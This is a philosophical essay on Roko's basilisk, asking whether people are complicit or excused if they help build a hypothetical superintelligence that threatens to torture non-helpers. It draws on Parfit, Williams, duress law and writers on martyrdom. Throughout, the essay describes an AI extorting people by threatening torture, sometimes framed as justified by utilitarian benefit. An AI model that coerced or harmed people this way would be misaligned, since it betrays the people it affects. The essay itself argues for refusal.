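Dividing the credit for an outcome equally can overstate what one person contributed. In a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise the lift. If a fifth person joins, an equal split credits each of them with saving twenty lives, although the fifth saved nobody. Likewise, someone who helps build the agent may add nothing to its chances of being built, even if all the helpers together made it possible.

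The agent gains nothing by threatening someone whose help would make no difference, so it has reason to threaten only people who would improve its chances. Improving its chances endangers others. The people with the most reason to fear the threat are therefore the ones whose help would do the most harm, which is a problem for the argument for complying.

Help could also fall between these two cases, worth something to the agent but still below p/N. With a billion refusers, though, this covers only contributions of less than one in ten billion, and an agent seems unlikely to go to much trouble for so little.

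A better objection is that the agent may threaten whole groups. One person's twenty dollars might be useless to it, but it might benefit greatly from collecting that amount from each of a million people. It would then have a reason to threaten all of them, and each could say that their own money hardly mattered.

Parfit discusses a similar excuse in a case about torturers. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

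The torturers are clearly still doing wrong, and Parfit offers two explanations. If pain can worsen by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal of suffering. If it can't, each acts wrongly by joining a group that together inflicts severe pain. Parfit believes that pain can worsen unnoticeably, but he prefers to appeal to what the group does because fewer people would dispute that explanation.

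A million people who each send the basilisk twenty dollars are in much the same position. Their excuse is weaker than the torturers' because it concerns small chances rather than small pains. Parfit grants that an unnoticeable benefit may not be a benefit at all, but a small chance is certainly a chance. A nuclear engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but not the same risk of killing a million. If the million donors together raise the agent's chance of existing by ten percentage points, each donor raises it by one in ten million on average. If there are a billion refusers and the agent, once built, has a 1% chance of punishing them, each donor adds one expected victim.

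It is harder to say what is wrong with help that really changes nothing. Suppose the agent is already certain to exist, and one more person joins the project only for their own safety. Two of Parfit's examples support different answers. In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither person made a difference, but both acted wrongly, because together they killed him. In the other, someone has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person, who knows this, saves a third person's life in a way that unavoidably kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks the second person does the right thing and the poisoner is the real murderer.

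Someone who joins the basilisk project late resembles this rescuer, because joining adds no victims and prevents one person's torture. Parfit's account therefore seems to permit complying if the agent will be built anyway.

The legal philosopher John Gardner would probably agree that the latecomer is not complicit, because he argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that nobody can be an accomplice without making a causal contribution. On his account, accomplices affect the world by affecting what the principal (the person who commits the wrong) does. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, takes the opposite view, that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame whether or not they succeed in contributing to it.

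Both views condemn help that might matter, so they disagree only about help that the person knows to be useless. A real target is very unlikely to know that their help is useless. Someone who thinks the agent has a 10% chance of existing does not think it is inevitable. The agent also has the least reason to demand useless help.

### If someone else would build it anyway

People often defend work on a harmful project by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he turns it down, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would speed up the research.

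Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, seems to imply that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is wrong. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons, and Williams finds it absurd to expect him to drop that commitment just because other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more well-being. He sees this demand as an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense of what makes his actions his own.

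Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) gives the utilitarian reply that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having, and that only the utilitarian principle can answer that question. The challenge is fair because a person can be deeply committed to something pointless or cruel, but opposition to building a torturer would pass almost any test of a worthwhile commitment.

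George also has a better excuse than someone who helps the basilisk. His taking the job does some good only because he would work less eagerly than his rival. The basilisk demands real help, so someone who joined its project to slow it down would secretly be refusing, and could expect to be punished if the basilisk found out.

Replacement is also rarely complete. If George declines and the rival accepts, the rival leaves some other work undone, and the field has one fewer chemist than it could have had. With donations there may be no replacement at all, since other donors seldom give more to make up for one person who gives nothing. If others did make up 95% of whatever the target withheld, the target's help in the example with a billion refusers would still add one in 20 million to the agent's chance of existing. That amounts to half an expected victim, which is 500 times the risk the target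 avoids by helping.

If others would fully replace the target's help, that help would add no victims, but the agent would also gain nothing by extorting it. So someone who says "they will build it without me" is giving a reason to doubt that the threat is aimed at them.

The claim can also be partly self-fulfilling. If everyone who could build the agent joins in because they expect the others to, they will build it, even though each might have preferred that nobody did. Parfit discusses cases in which each person makes the best choice given what the others do, but the group gets a worse result than it could have. He argues that, besides responding well to other people's choices, a person in such a case should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade it to.

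The basilisk punishes nobody if everyone complies, and it never exists if everyone refuses. Refusal is the better outcome and the easier one to reach. Universal compliance requires everyone to give whatever the agent demands, fails if a single person holds out, and in the malign version still ends in disaster. Refusal requires no sacrifice and does not have to be universal, because the project fails if enough of the people it needs stay away.

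If helping one basilisk only made an equally bad rival less likely, it might add few victims overall. But a target who takes that rival into account must also consider the risk that it would punish them for helping.

### Responsibility for what the agent does after a refusal

Someone who refuses may be told that any harm that follows will be their fault. Williams's other famous case is about this accusation. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of shooting one captive himself, after which the soldiers will free the others. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty.

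Utilitarianism implies that Jim should shoot, and that he is responsible for the twenty deaths if he doesn't. Williams calls this negative responsibility, the idea that a person is as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. He accepts that the deaths would in some sense be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but denies that Jim would have made Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, because he could still choose not to kill anyone.

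Even so, Williams thinks that the utilitarian is probably right about what Jim should do. He objects that utilitarians find the answer obvious, and reach it without giving any weight to the difference between Jim's killing someone and Pedro's doing so. Critics have doubted whether the difference matters as much as he supposes. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* raises the question of whether a famine's cause should affect a donor's decision, when the starving people need the same help whether the cause was drought or government corruption.

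Alan Gewirth, another philosopher, put much more weight on the threatener's role in a 1981 article. In his example, which Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explains for students, terrorists credibly threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by him, and that Abrams would not be responsible for the deaths in the city. He bases this on a "principle of the intervening action". Under this principle, a person is not morally responsible for a harm if their choice leads to it only through the later act of someone else who knows the circumstances and either intends the harm or acts recklessly.

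The principle would support refusing the basilisk, but as Pomona College notes, it gives the same answer even when meeting the demand would violate nobody's rights. Suppose the terrorists only wanted Abrams to sing a song. If he refused and they blew up the city, the principle would clear him of all responsibility, which is hard to accept. It would also make Abrams completely responsible if he gave in and tortured his mother, as if the terrorists' threat had nothing to do with it.

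Using the principle to defend refusing raises another problem, because the principle would also excuse a person who helps to build the basilisk. The helper does not torture anyone either, since the torture happens only because the agent later knowingly chooses to inflict it. The principle would likewise excuse someone who sold a gun to a man who had announced that he would commit a murder. The complicity argument needs some way to hold the helper responsible without blaming the refuser equally.

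The most plausible difference is that the helper provides the means of doing wrong, while the refuser at most provides an occasion for it. The gun seller gives the murderer something to kill with. If a violent man has sworn to attack a stranger unless his ex-wife comes back to him, she gives him nothing by staying away. Someone who helps to build the basilisk gives it about as much as anyone could, since it could do nothing without its builders. White's argument that threateners illegitimately shift responsibility also supports this distinction.

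Gardner would be less ready to excuse the refuser. In his version of Jim's case, kidnappers order a captive to torture one innocent person. They say that if the captive refuses, they will torture a hundred, and that this will be the captive's fault. Gardner thinks they are right that the captive would be at fault, but that they leave out their own fault. He argues that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice to it, though it usually doesn't, because people are generally better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's.

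The case for refusing the basilisk does not depend on who is right about this. Jim saves nineteen people by complying, while the basilisk's target saves one person and puts others in more danger. Even someone who accepted full responsibility for the consequences of either choice would have reason to refuse, provided the help made a difference and enough other people were at risk.

The balance changes if the agent would punish others for the target's refusal. Suppose it would hold a million strangers hostage against this one target, and each of them would face the same 1% chance of torture if it existed. In the billion-refuser example, complying would then spare about 1,000 expected victims and add ten. The case would resemble Jim's, and counting victims alone would favour complying. This result holds only if the agent singles out this target. If it held the same number of hostages against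 every refuser, helping it to exist would endanger all those hostages too, and the threshold would return to p/N.

### When building the agent would do good

In the benevolent version, helping to build the agent might be right, but not because of the threat. If the agent would cure diseases and end poverty, people have a reason to help whether or not it would punish them for holding back. The threat adds only a self-interested reason.

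Someone who helps for the sake of the good, and would have done so anyway, is not giving in, and by Nozick's conditions has not been coerced. The threat also does not cancel the reasons for helping. A doctor who stopped treating patients because a gunman had ordered her to treat them would be letting the gunman affect her decision in another way. (A policy of ignoring such demands may have benefits of its own, by discouraging later threats.)

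A threat also can't increase what people owe. Roko's agent wanted potential donors to give up all their disposable income. Many people would call giving that much supererogatory, meaning morally good but beyond duty. If they are right, someone who gives a tenth has done nothing wrong, even though the agent wanted the rest.

Helping to build the benevolent agent may still make one complicit, because it makes the punishments more likely as well as the cures. Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold in *On Complicity and Compromise* that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, while still being wrong in itself.

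Suppose the agent would save 100 million lives and torture a thousand people who had not helped build it. If one person's help raises the agent's chance of existing by one in a million, then in expectation it saves 100 lives and adds 0.001 torture victims. On these numbers, helping looks right unless torture is more than 100,000 times as bad as death. Some people would still object to helping an agent that tortures anyone for the benefit of others. But the calculation is the same whether or not the helper is one of the people under threat.

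The condition that there be no other way matters because the agent's builders could try to leave the punishments out. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if he had expected some design to torture people who hadn't helped, he "would just build a different AI instead". That would keep all the good without the victims. A defender of the threat could answer that it makes the agent arrive sooner, so more people would die waiting without it. But a donor who cares about those people can give early without being threatened, and an agent that already exists cannot save any of them by torturing someone who gave too little.

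Whether an agent that tortures refusers could count as benevolent depends partly on what "benevolent" means. If it means trying to produce the most total welfare, Roko's agent could qualify, since Roko thought its punishments were unjust but utilitarian. In the ordinary sense, a benevolent person cares about each person affected, and nobody would call a doctor benevolent for curing thousands if he also tortured everyone who hadn't donated to the hospital. Yudkowsky's refusal to call such an AI friendly fits this ordinary sense better.

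The label is also doubtful for a practical reason. An agent that would torture people for a good cause has shown that it will do terrible things whenever it judges the benefits large enough, and nobody can be sure that it would harm only refusers. Even a small chance that it would harm everyone could outweigh the good it promised. If there were a 2% chance that the agent in the last example would kill all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be 160 million, more than the number it was supposed to save.

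A person who wants the cures without the torture can help build an AI that makes no such threats. The basilisk might well punish them for it, since they would be helping a competitor.

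## When a threat excuses giving in

Someone who helps the basilisk out of terror may act wrongly and still deserve little blame. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish justifications from excuses. An act is justified if it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. It is excused if it was wrong but the person is not fully to blame. A man who breaks a window to rescue a child from a fire has a justification, whereas a man who breaks it while sleepwalking has an excuse.

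### Aristotle and Hobbes on fear

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle imagines a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless the man does something shameful. Aristotle asks whether obeying would be voluntary, and compares the man to sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody wants to lose cargo, but any sensible person would do so to save the crew. Aristotle calls such acts "mixed" but thinks they are closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the person has the power to do them or not. The man who obeys the tyrant contributes to what happens, unlike a man carried off by the wind.

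Fear therefore leaves room for praise and blame. According to Aristotle, people sometimes deserve praise for enduring something base or painful for the sake of a noble end, which is close to saying that they have a justification. When they do what they ought not to do under pressure that "overstrains human nature" and that no one could withstand, they have an excuse and deserve pardon, but not praise. But there may be acts that a person should refuse to do even if refusing means death after terrible suffering. His example is Alcmaeon, who kills his mother in a play by Euripides. In the legend, Alcmaeon's father ordered the killing and threatened to curse him if he disobeyed, and Aristotle thought the things that supposedly forced him were absurd. The curse is more like the basilisk's threat than the tyrant's hostages are, because Alcmaeon had to imagine the harm that would follow.

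Thomas Hobbes was far more lenient about immediate danger. He argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that the terror of "present death" totally excuses a person who breaks the law, because no law can oblige people to give up their own preservation. He adds that such a law would be useless anyway, because a person under threat would reason that refusing means dying now, while committing the crime means dying later. He makes no exception here for killing an innocent person.

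But Hobbes excuses only the fear of bodily harm, and only when the person can see no way out except the crime. If I kill a man because I expect him to kill me when he gets the chance, I commit a crime, since I had time to ask the sovereign for protection. Hobbes also doesn't excuse people who break the law because others have persuaded them that spirits will hurt them for doing or omitting certain things. He argues that no law could hold if everyone could break it because of a private vision.

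Someone who fears the basilisk could fairly object that engineers might really build a superintelligence, unlike a ghost. But Hobbes was worried about beliefs that nobody else can check, and nobody can check how a future machine would treat people who had not helped it. A better objection is that no sovereign could protect anyone from a superintelligence. Hobbes does excuse captives from obeying the law while they are in an enemy's power. But nobody is in the basilisk's power yet, and governments could still prevent people from building it.

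### The legal defence of duress

Most legal systems today are stricter than Hobbes about immediate threats. In the common law, which developed in the English courts and spread to many other countries, the defence of duress usually has five requirements:

1. The threat was of death or serious injury.
2. The harm was imminent.
3. The defendant had no reasonable opportunity to escape it.
4. A person of ordinary firmness would also have given in.
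5. The defendant was not at fault for getting into the situation.

*Duress* (2017), a Massachusetts jury instruction, adds that the threat must be present throughout the crime. A getaway driver who acts at gunpoint therefore loses the defence if he keeps driving for the robbers after the gunman has left.

The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, is more generous. Section 2.09 excuses people who were coerced by unlawful force, or the threat of it, against themselves or anyone else, if "a person of reasonable firmness" in their situation could not have resisted, according to the encyclopedia entry *Excuse*. The Code does not separately require the harm to be deadly or imminent, though both factors affect whether a firm person could have resisted. People who recklessly put themselves in a situation where coercion was probable cannot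 use the defence. The same entry mentions a chiropractor who said that a gangster had threatened to kill him unless he filed false medical claims.

The Code deals with justification in a separate section on the "choice of evils", which allows people to break the law if they believe this is necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. A threat can excuse someone who fails this test. If a gang threatens to break a man's legs unless he helps burn down a warehouse, helping may not be the lesser evil, but a jury could still decide that nobody of ordinary firmness would have refused.

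### Killing under duress

English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the leading case, *R v Howe & Bannister*, in 1987. A 35-year-old man named Murray had driven three younger men and a 17-year-old boy to a public lavatory. Two of the men, Howe and Bannister, aged 19 and 20, kicked and punched the boy under threat of similar treatment if they disobeyed Murray, and the third man strangled him. The following night, Howe and Bannister strangled another teenager on Murray's orders.

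The judges held that duress was no defence to murder, either for the killer or for an accomplice. They overruled their court's 1975 decision in the case of Lynch, who had driven gunmen to a killing. Lord Hailsham thought a reasonable man might reflect that another innocent life is worth at least as much as his own. Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law should give anyone the right to choose that one innocent person be killed rather than another.

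Lord Mackay's argument shows that killing under duress is not justified, but someone can accept that and still think it should be excused. An excuse gives nobody a right to do anything and only affects how much others should blame or punish a person afterwards. According to Australia's Attorney-General's Department, a committee that drafted a model criminal code for the country found no principled reason to treat murder differently from other crimes. The committee thought that juries could rely on the general requirements of a reasonable belief in the threat and a reasonable response to it.

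The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen defended the English rule on practical grounds. He argued that if threats excused crimes, criminals could give their agents immunity by threatening them. This counts against an excuse, since people may give in more readily if they expect to go unpunished. It would matter less for the basilisk, because someone who fears centuries of torture is unlikely to care much about other people's disapproval.

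The hardest modern case is that of Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1997), the appeal judgment of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), describes what happened. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, Erdemović and seven others from his unit went to a farm near the town of Pilica. During the day, about 20 buses brought some 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys there. Soldiers led them into a field in groups of ten and shot them from behind. The killing lasted about five hours, and Erdemović thought he had personally killed about 70 people.

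Erdemović testified that he had refused at first. He was told that if he didn't want to shoot, he could give someone else his rifle and stand in line with the victims. He said he had seen an officer order a man's death for disobedience, and he was also afraid for his wife and baby son. He tried to spare one prisoner, who said he had rescued Serbs, but the commander wanted no witnesses. Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years in prison. They gave him no credit for duress because his own testimony was the only evidence of it.

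The appeal judges decided that he had not understood his plea and must enter a new one. They also ruled, by three votes to two, that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people. He later pleaded guilty to a war crime and received a five-year prison sentence.

The *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah* (1997) contains the majority's main reasoning. The judges found that legal systems agree that duress reduces blame but disagree about whether it can completely excuse killing. They therefore chose a rule by its likely effects. Commanders in wartime often threaten soldiers who hesitate to commit atrocities, and the judges wanted the law to protect the civilians who would be the victims. They also expected more fortitude from soldiers than from civilians, since a soldier's job involves the risk of violent death.

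Erdemović's case is difficult because his death would not have saved anyone. If he had joined the line of prisoners, the others would have shot them anyway. Courts had disagreed about such cases after the Second World War. An Italian court acquitted a man named Masetti, who had organised the execution of two partisans under orders, because his death would not have helped them. A Norwegian court refused to excuse three policemen who had taken part in an execution, although it accepted that the Nazis would have shot them for refusing.

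McDonald and Vohrah rejected any exception for victims who were certain to die. They did not want courts to weigh lives against one another, and they thought the exception was inconsistent. Under it, courts would acquit a man who shot doomed prisoners to save himself but convict a father who shot strangers to save his child, even though expecting the father to refuse is just as unrealistic.

*Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997) argued that the ordinary rules of duress should apply to killing too. Cassese's conditions resemble the common-law ones, but he also required that the crime not be disproportionate to the threat. He thought that someone who killed another person to save his own life might never meet this condition. He could meet it if other people would have killed the victim anyway, and Cassese wanted a trial court to decide whether that was true in Erdemović's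 case.

One of Cassese's examples is a van driver who discovers on arrival that he has been carrying prisoners to their execution. To ensure his silence, the killers order him to shoot one of the prisoners or be shot himself. In another, guards tell a starved and beaten camp inmate that they will gouge out his eyes unless he kills a fellow prisoner, whom they are about to beat to death anyway. Cassese did not believe anyone could call this inmate a criminal for giving in.

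These examples are persuasive, but they combine an unbearable threat with a victim whom nobody can save. Cassese doubted that the defence could succeed when refusing would save the victim. The basilisk's future victims could still be spared, because the agent may never exist. People who help to build it make the victims' torture more likely.

### Whether the basilisk's helpers would have an excuse

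A court is unlikely to hear this defence, since helping to develop AI is not generally a crime. The legal requirements are still a useful guide to moral blame, because each reflects a common reason for or against leniency.

The basilisk's punishment is grave enough, even if the copy it tortures would not be the same person as the target, because the Model Penal Code also covers threats against other people. The punishment's low probability is more of a problem. In *Lynch*, Lord Simon described a man with a pistol at his back that would "in all probability" go off if he disobeyed. Suppose instead that a gunman has a thousand pistols, only one loaded, and will fire one at random at a hostage who refuses to help him torture a stranger. Refusing carries a 0.1% risk of being shot, the same as the basilisk's probability in the 2026 LessWrong post, and few people would excuse the hostage for helping.

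An excuse depends on how hard the pressure was to resist. The expected harm from the basilisk may be far greater than from a bullet, since it threatens centuries of torture, but that doesn't necessarily make the threat harder to resist. Someone who calmly multiplies a small probability by an enormous harm, and then takes a job on the project, has been persuaded by an argument rather than overwhelmed by fear. That person has made a mistake if the argument is bad, and even a good argument shows only what is in their own interest. Someone who cannot sleep or work because of the same 0.1% chance has a better claim to leniency.

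The basilisk's threat clearly fails the imminence requirement. The basilisk might arrive in decades or never, and it can't hurt anyone until people have finished building it. The excuse is weaker still because the work takes so long. A bank teller threatened with acid has to decide within seconds, but an engineer who spends ten years on the project can reconsider every day and ask other people for advice. Coercion can last for years, as it does under a dictatorship, and the chiropractor's gangster presumably wanted more than one false claim. But the secret police and the gangster already exist and could act at any time during those years, whereas the basilisk can't act while its helpers are still building it.

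Whether the target can escape is less clear. Moving house or calling the police would not help against a superintelligence. The target could campaign against the project or work on a safer AI, but one person's efforts might make little difference, and the target would still be in danger if the project went ahead. A believer who expects the agent to be built anyway may honestly see no way out. But complying isn't a reliable way out either, because the agent might punish its helpers, or a rival might punish them for helping. People whose fear comes from an anxiety spiral may also be able to escape it through treatment, even if they can't recognise that as a way out.

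A sincere believer in Roko's basilisk might meet the requirement of ordinary firmness. The Model Penal Code applies the test to a firm person in the defendant's situation, and a firm person who was convinced that torture would follow might well give in. The prosecution could point out that many people have heard of the basilisk and gone on with their lives, but most of them didn't believe in it, so their calm isn't evidence of firmness.

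English law avoids that result by also requiring the belief to be reasonable. Someone who commits a crime because he misreads a harmless remark as a death threat has no defence of duress if no sensible person would have read it that way. Moral blame seems to depend more on sincere belief than the law does. If a woman gives her savings to the basilisk's builders because she is certain that nothing else will save her from endless torture, it would be harsh to judge her as though she had done it for profit. She may deserve some criticism for how she became certain, perhaps because she refused to listen to objections. If her certainty comes from a mental illness, she may deserve none, but then her excuse is the illness rather than the threat.

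Most targets would pass the test of fault, because reading a blog post is not reckless. It is different for someone who joined the project for money or prestige, later learned what the agent would do, and stayed because they were afraid. Cassese would deny the defence to a soldier who freely joined a unit that was set on committing war crimes, or who discovered its purpose after joining and failed to leave. A person who joined only because of the threat did not join freely. People who frightened others into helping would have a much weaker claim to the defence, even if they were frightened themselves.

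Cassese's remaining condition, proportion, fails whenever a target's help adds more suffering for others than it spares the target, as it usually would if many people had refused. *Howe* might not apply directly, because murder normally requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, and most of the basilisk's helpers would only want to be safe. But the moral idea behind *Howe*, that people may not save themselves by sacrificing the lives of innocent strangers, still counts against them.

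A full excuse is therefore hard to justify, even for a sincere believer. A partial excuse is much easier to justify, and how much it reduces the blame should depend on what the person did. Someone who sends the project twenty dollars during a panic and regrets it the next week deserves hardly any blame, while someone who leads the project for ten years deserves a great deal, unless they were terrified the whole time.

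### Whether morality can demand heroism

The usual objection to a strict view is that law and morality should not demand heroism. The South African judge Frans Rumpff made this point in a case that the judges in Howe's and Erdemović's appeals had to consider. He wrote that ordinary people value their own lives more than somebody else's, and that only heroes deliberately give up their lives for others. A court that convicts someone for killing under extreme duress holds them to a higher standard than the average person could meet. The official commentary on the Model Penal Code calls it hypocritical for judges to impose a standard they would not be prepared to say they could meet themselves.

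McDonald and Vohrah replied that the law does not demand heroism if it takes the threat into account in sentencing. A judge can reduce the punishment, in some cases to nothing. Cassese objected that a conviction still means the court thinks the defendant should have acted differently. Someone who thinks the camp inmate should have let the guards take his eyes ought to say so openly, and not use a token sentence to obscure that judgment.

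Cassese is right about what a conviction means. But courts must either convict or acquit, and the public can't tell from an acquittal whether the defendant did the right thing or did the wrong thing under unbearable pressure. Ordinary moral judgement can distinguish the two. We can say that a frightened person was wrong to comply, that most of us would have done no better, and that we don't blame them.

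A critic might press the point further. If nobody could have withstood the pressure, it makes little sense to say that the person should have withstood it, since people can't have a duty to do the impossible. This is convincing when fear leaves somebody literally unable to act otherwise. Duress is rarely like that. Lord Kilbrandon, in *Lynch*, described giving in as a "calculated decision" to do what one knows to be wrong. Years of work for the basilisk would take thousands of such decisions, and it is hard to believe that every one of them was beyond the person's control. (Whether people have a duty to accept great suffering for the sake of others, or whether that is supererogatory, is a further question.)

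The excuse also cannot guide someone who is still deciding whether to help the basilisk, because it concerns whether they would be forgiven afterward, not what they should do. Planning to rely on forgiveness would even weaken the excuse, since someone calm enough to make that plan is probably able to refuse.

How much pressure a person can withstand also depends on whether others support them. On the day of the killings at the farm, a lieutenant colonel ordered Erdemović to help shoot about 500 more men in a public building in Pilica. He testified that this time he refused, with the backing of three comrades.

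## Martyrdom and refusal on principle

Three comrades backed Erdemović when he refused, but other people have refused alone, expecting to die for it. Martyrdom means accepting suffering or death rather than doing what one judges to be wrong. Someone who refuses to help the basilisk because helping would be wrong, and expects to be tortured for it, has a martyr's motive even if the basilisk never exists.

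### What counts as martyrdom

The word "martyr" comes from the Greek for "witness". The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote in *The Summa Theologica* that martyrdom consists in standing firmly by truth and justice against persecution. His idea was in some ways narrower than the usual modern one, because he thought a martyr had to die for the Christian faith. Prison or exile counted only if it proved fatal. But he thought that any good deed done, or sin avoided, for God's sake could count as the cause of faith, so he considered John the Baptist a martyr although he died for condemning adultery. Aquinas held that dying for a truth of geometry is not martyrdom, because geometry has nothing to do with faith, but that someone who died rather than tell a lie about geometry could be a martyr, because lying is a sin.

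Martyrdom differs from suicide because the martyr does not want to die and would be glad if the threat went away. Aquinas thought suicide was always wrong, so he had trouble explaining why the Church honoured as martyrs some women who had drowned themselves to escape men who threatened their chastity. He could only repeat Augustine's suggestion that the Church might have had divine authority for honouring them.

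Aquinas also held that martyrs should not seek punishment. People should be ready to suffer if necessary, but should not give anyone an occasion to act unjustly. (He admitted that some holy martyrs had given themselves up voluntarily, out of zeal or love for others.) He thought that enduring death is praiseworthy only for the good it serves. On this view, someone who refuses the basilisk has no reason to taunt it, and loses nothing of value if the punishment never comes. Being ready to suffer also suits such an uncertain threat, because the person accepts a risk of torture that may never happen.

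Martyrdom is harder to separate from sacrifice for the sake of a result. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades would have no reason to do so if he knew his body would not protect them. A martyr has a reason to refuse even if refusing saves nobody. Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest, volunteered to die in place of another prisoner at Auschwitz. He would have done nothing wrong by keeping quiet, so by the definition above he was not a martyr. Pope Paul VI nevertheless beatified him in 1971 as a "martyr of charity", which the encyclopedia article *Martyrdom, Theology of* describes as an extension of the older idea.

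The same article gives Augustine's rule of thumb that people are martyrs because of the cause they suffer for, not the punishment they receive. By this rule, many of the people a basilisk might torture would be victims but not martyrs. They might never have taken the threat seriously, or might have ignored it because they preferred to spend their money on holidays.

### Socrates and Leon of Salamis

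In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates, on trial for his life, tells the court about an earlier time when he risked death. The Thirty, a group of oligarchs who had taken power in Athens, ordered him and four other men to bring Leon from Salamis to be executed. The other four went to Salamis and arrested Leon, but Socrates went home. He thought the Thirty might have killed him for it if their government had not fallen soon afterwards.

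Socrates says the episode proves that he cared nothing for death but cared very much about not doing anything unjust. He did try to protect himself, though he would not arrest an innocent man to do so. He tells the same court that he had kept out of politics because anyone who publicly fought injustice in Athens would soon be dead, without having done any good.

Plato's *Gorgias* contains an argument for this attitude. Polus asks Socrates whether he would rather suffer wrong than do it. Socrates answers that he would like to avoid both, but would suffer wrong if he had to choose, because doing wrong is the greatest of evils. According to a note in *Gorgias (excerpt)*, "evil" in this dialogue means harm to the person who acts. So Socrates is making a claim about self-interest. He thinks people harm themselves more by doing wrong than others could by wronging them.

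If he is right, helping the basilisk is never in the target's self-interest, at least when helping is wrong. Complying leaves the target better off only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than c/H, where c is the harm to the target from complying and H is the harm from the punishment. If doing wrong is worse for the target than any torture, c is greater than H, so c/H is greater than 1, and no probability can fall by that much.

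Socrates gets Polus to admit that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. He then argues that whatever is more shameful must be either more painful or more harmful, and since doing wrong plainly isn't more painful, it must be more harmful. Polus should have denied that the more shameful act must be one or the other. An act can be shameful because of what it does to other people, without harming the person who does it more than torture would.

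Polus objects by imagining a man who is caught plotting to become a tyrant. His captors rack him, castrate him, burn out his eyes, make him watch as they torment his wife and children, and finally crucify him or burn him in pitch. Polus asks whether this man is happier than if he had escaped and ruled the city. In Plato's telling, Socrates replies that Polus is trying to frighten him instead of refuting him. He says that neither man is happy, but the one who escapes and becomes a tyrant is more wretched.

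Socrates is right that a gruesome description is not an argument, and this applies equally to descriptions of what the basilisk might do. But in Polus's example, Socrates has to claim that the successful tyrant has a worse life than the man who is caught and tortured, and few people will believe that.

A purely moral version of the claim is easier to defend. Someone can admit that torture would be far worse for them than a lifetime of guilt and still think they ought to risk torture rather than help torture others.

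### Kant's false witness

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a man who says he cannot resist his lust. The man would find that he could if he knew he would be hanged straight afterwards. Kant then supposes that the man's ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person whom the ruler wants to destroy. The man might not dare to say he would refuse, but he would have to admit that he could. Kant concludes that the man knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to.

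This is weak evidence about human abilities, because people can be wrong about what they can do. The example is more convincing about duty. A man who fully expects to give in can still see that he ought not to, so the size of the threat has not changed his view of what is right.

Later in the book, Kant describes an honest man under greater pressure. Powerful people want him to join in slandering someone innocent, such as Anne Boleyn, whom Henry VIII accused. They offer him gifts and high rank. When he declines, his friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, and his prince threatens him with prison and death. Finally his family, facing extreme poverty, begs him to yield, but he still refuses. Kant expects a young person who hears this story to feel the deepest admiration, and thinks virtue is worth so much here because it requires so much sacrifice, not because it brings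 any profit.

He also quotes the Roman poet Juvenal on Phalaris, a tyrant who was said to roast people alive inside a bronze bull. Juvenal tells a witness not to lie even if Phalaris brings in the bull and dictates the lie, because it is wrong to give up what makes life worth living in order to stay alive. This case is closer to the basilisk than the gallows case is, because the witness faces agony as well as death.

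### Mill and an all-powerful threatener

But the Thirty lost power within months, and neither Phalaris nor a prince can hurt anyone after death. John Stuart Mill considered a threat from a being without these limits.

In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), John Stuart Mill answered Henry Mansel, whom *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy* describes as a disciple of the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton. Mansel had argued that God's goodness is only analogous to human goodness, so people cannot safely judge God's conduct by human standards. Mill replied that if he were convinced that the world had a ruler whose principles the highest human morality did not approve, he would bear his fate as best he could, but he would not call such a being good. "Whatever power such a being may have over me", he wrote, "he shall not compel me to worship him." If it could send him to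 hell for refusing, then "to hell I will go".

Mill's case is the closest of these to the basilisk, because the being he describes could torture him forever. He could not hide from it, wait for it to lose power or escape by dying, and refusing would not weaken it or protect anyone else. Mill was prepared to refuse even though it wanted only praise.

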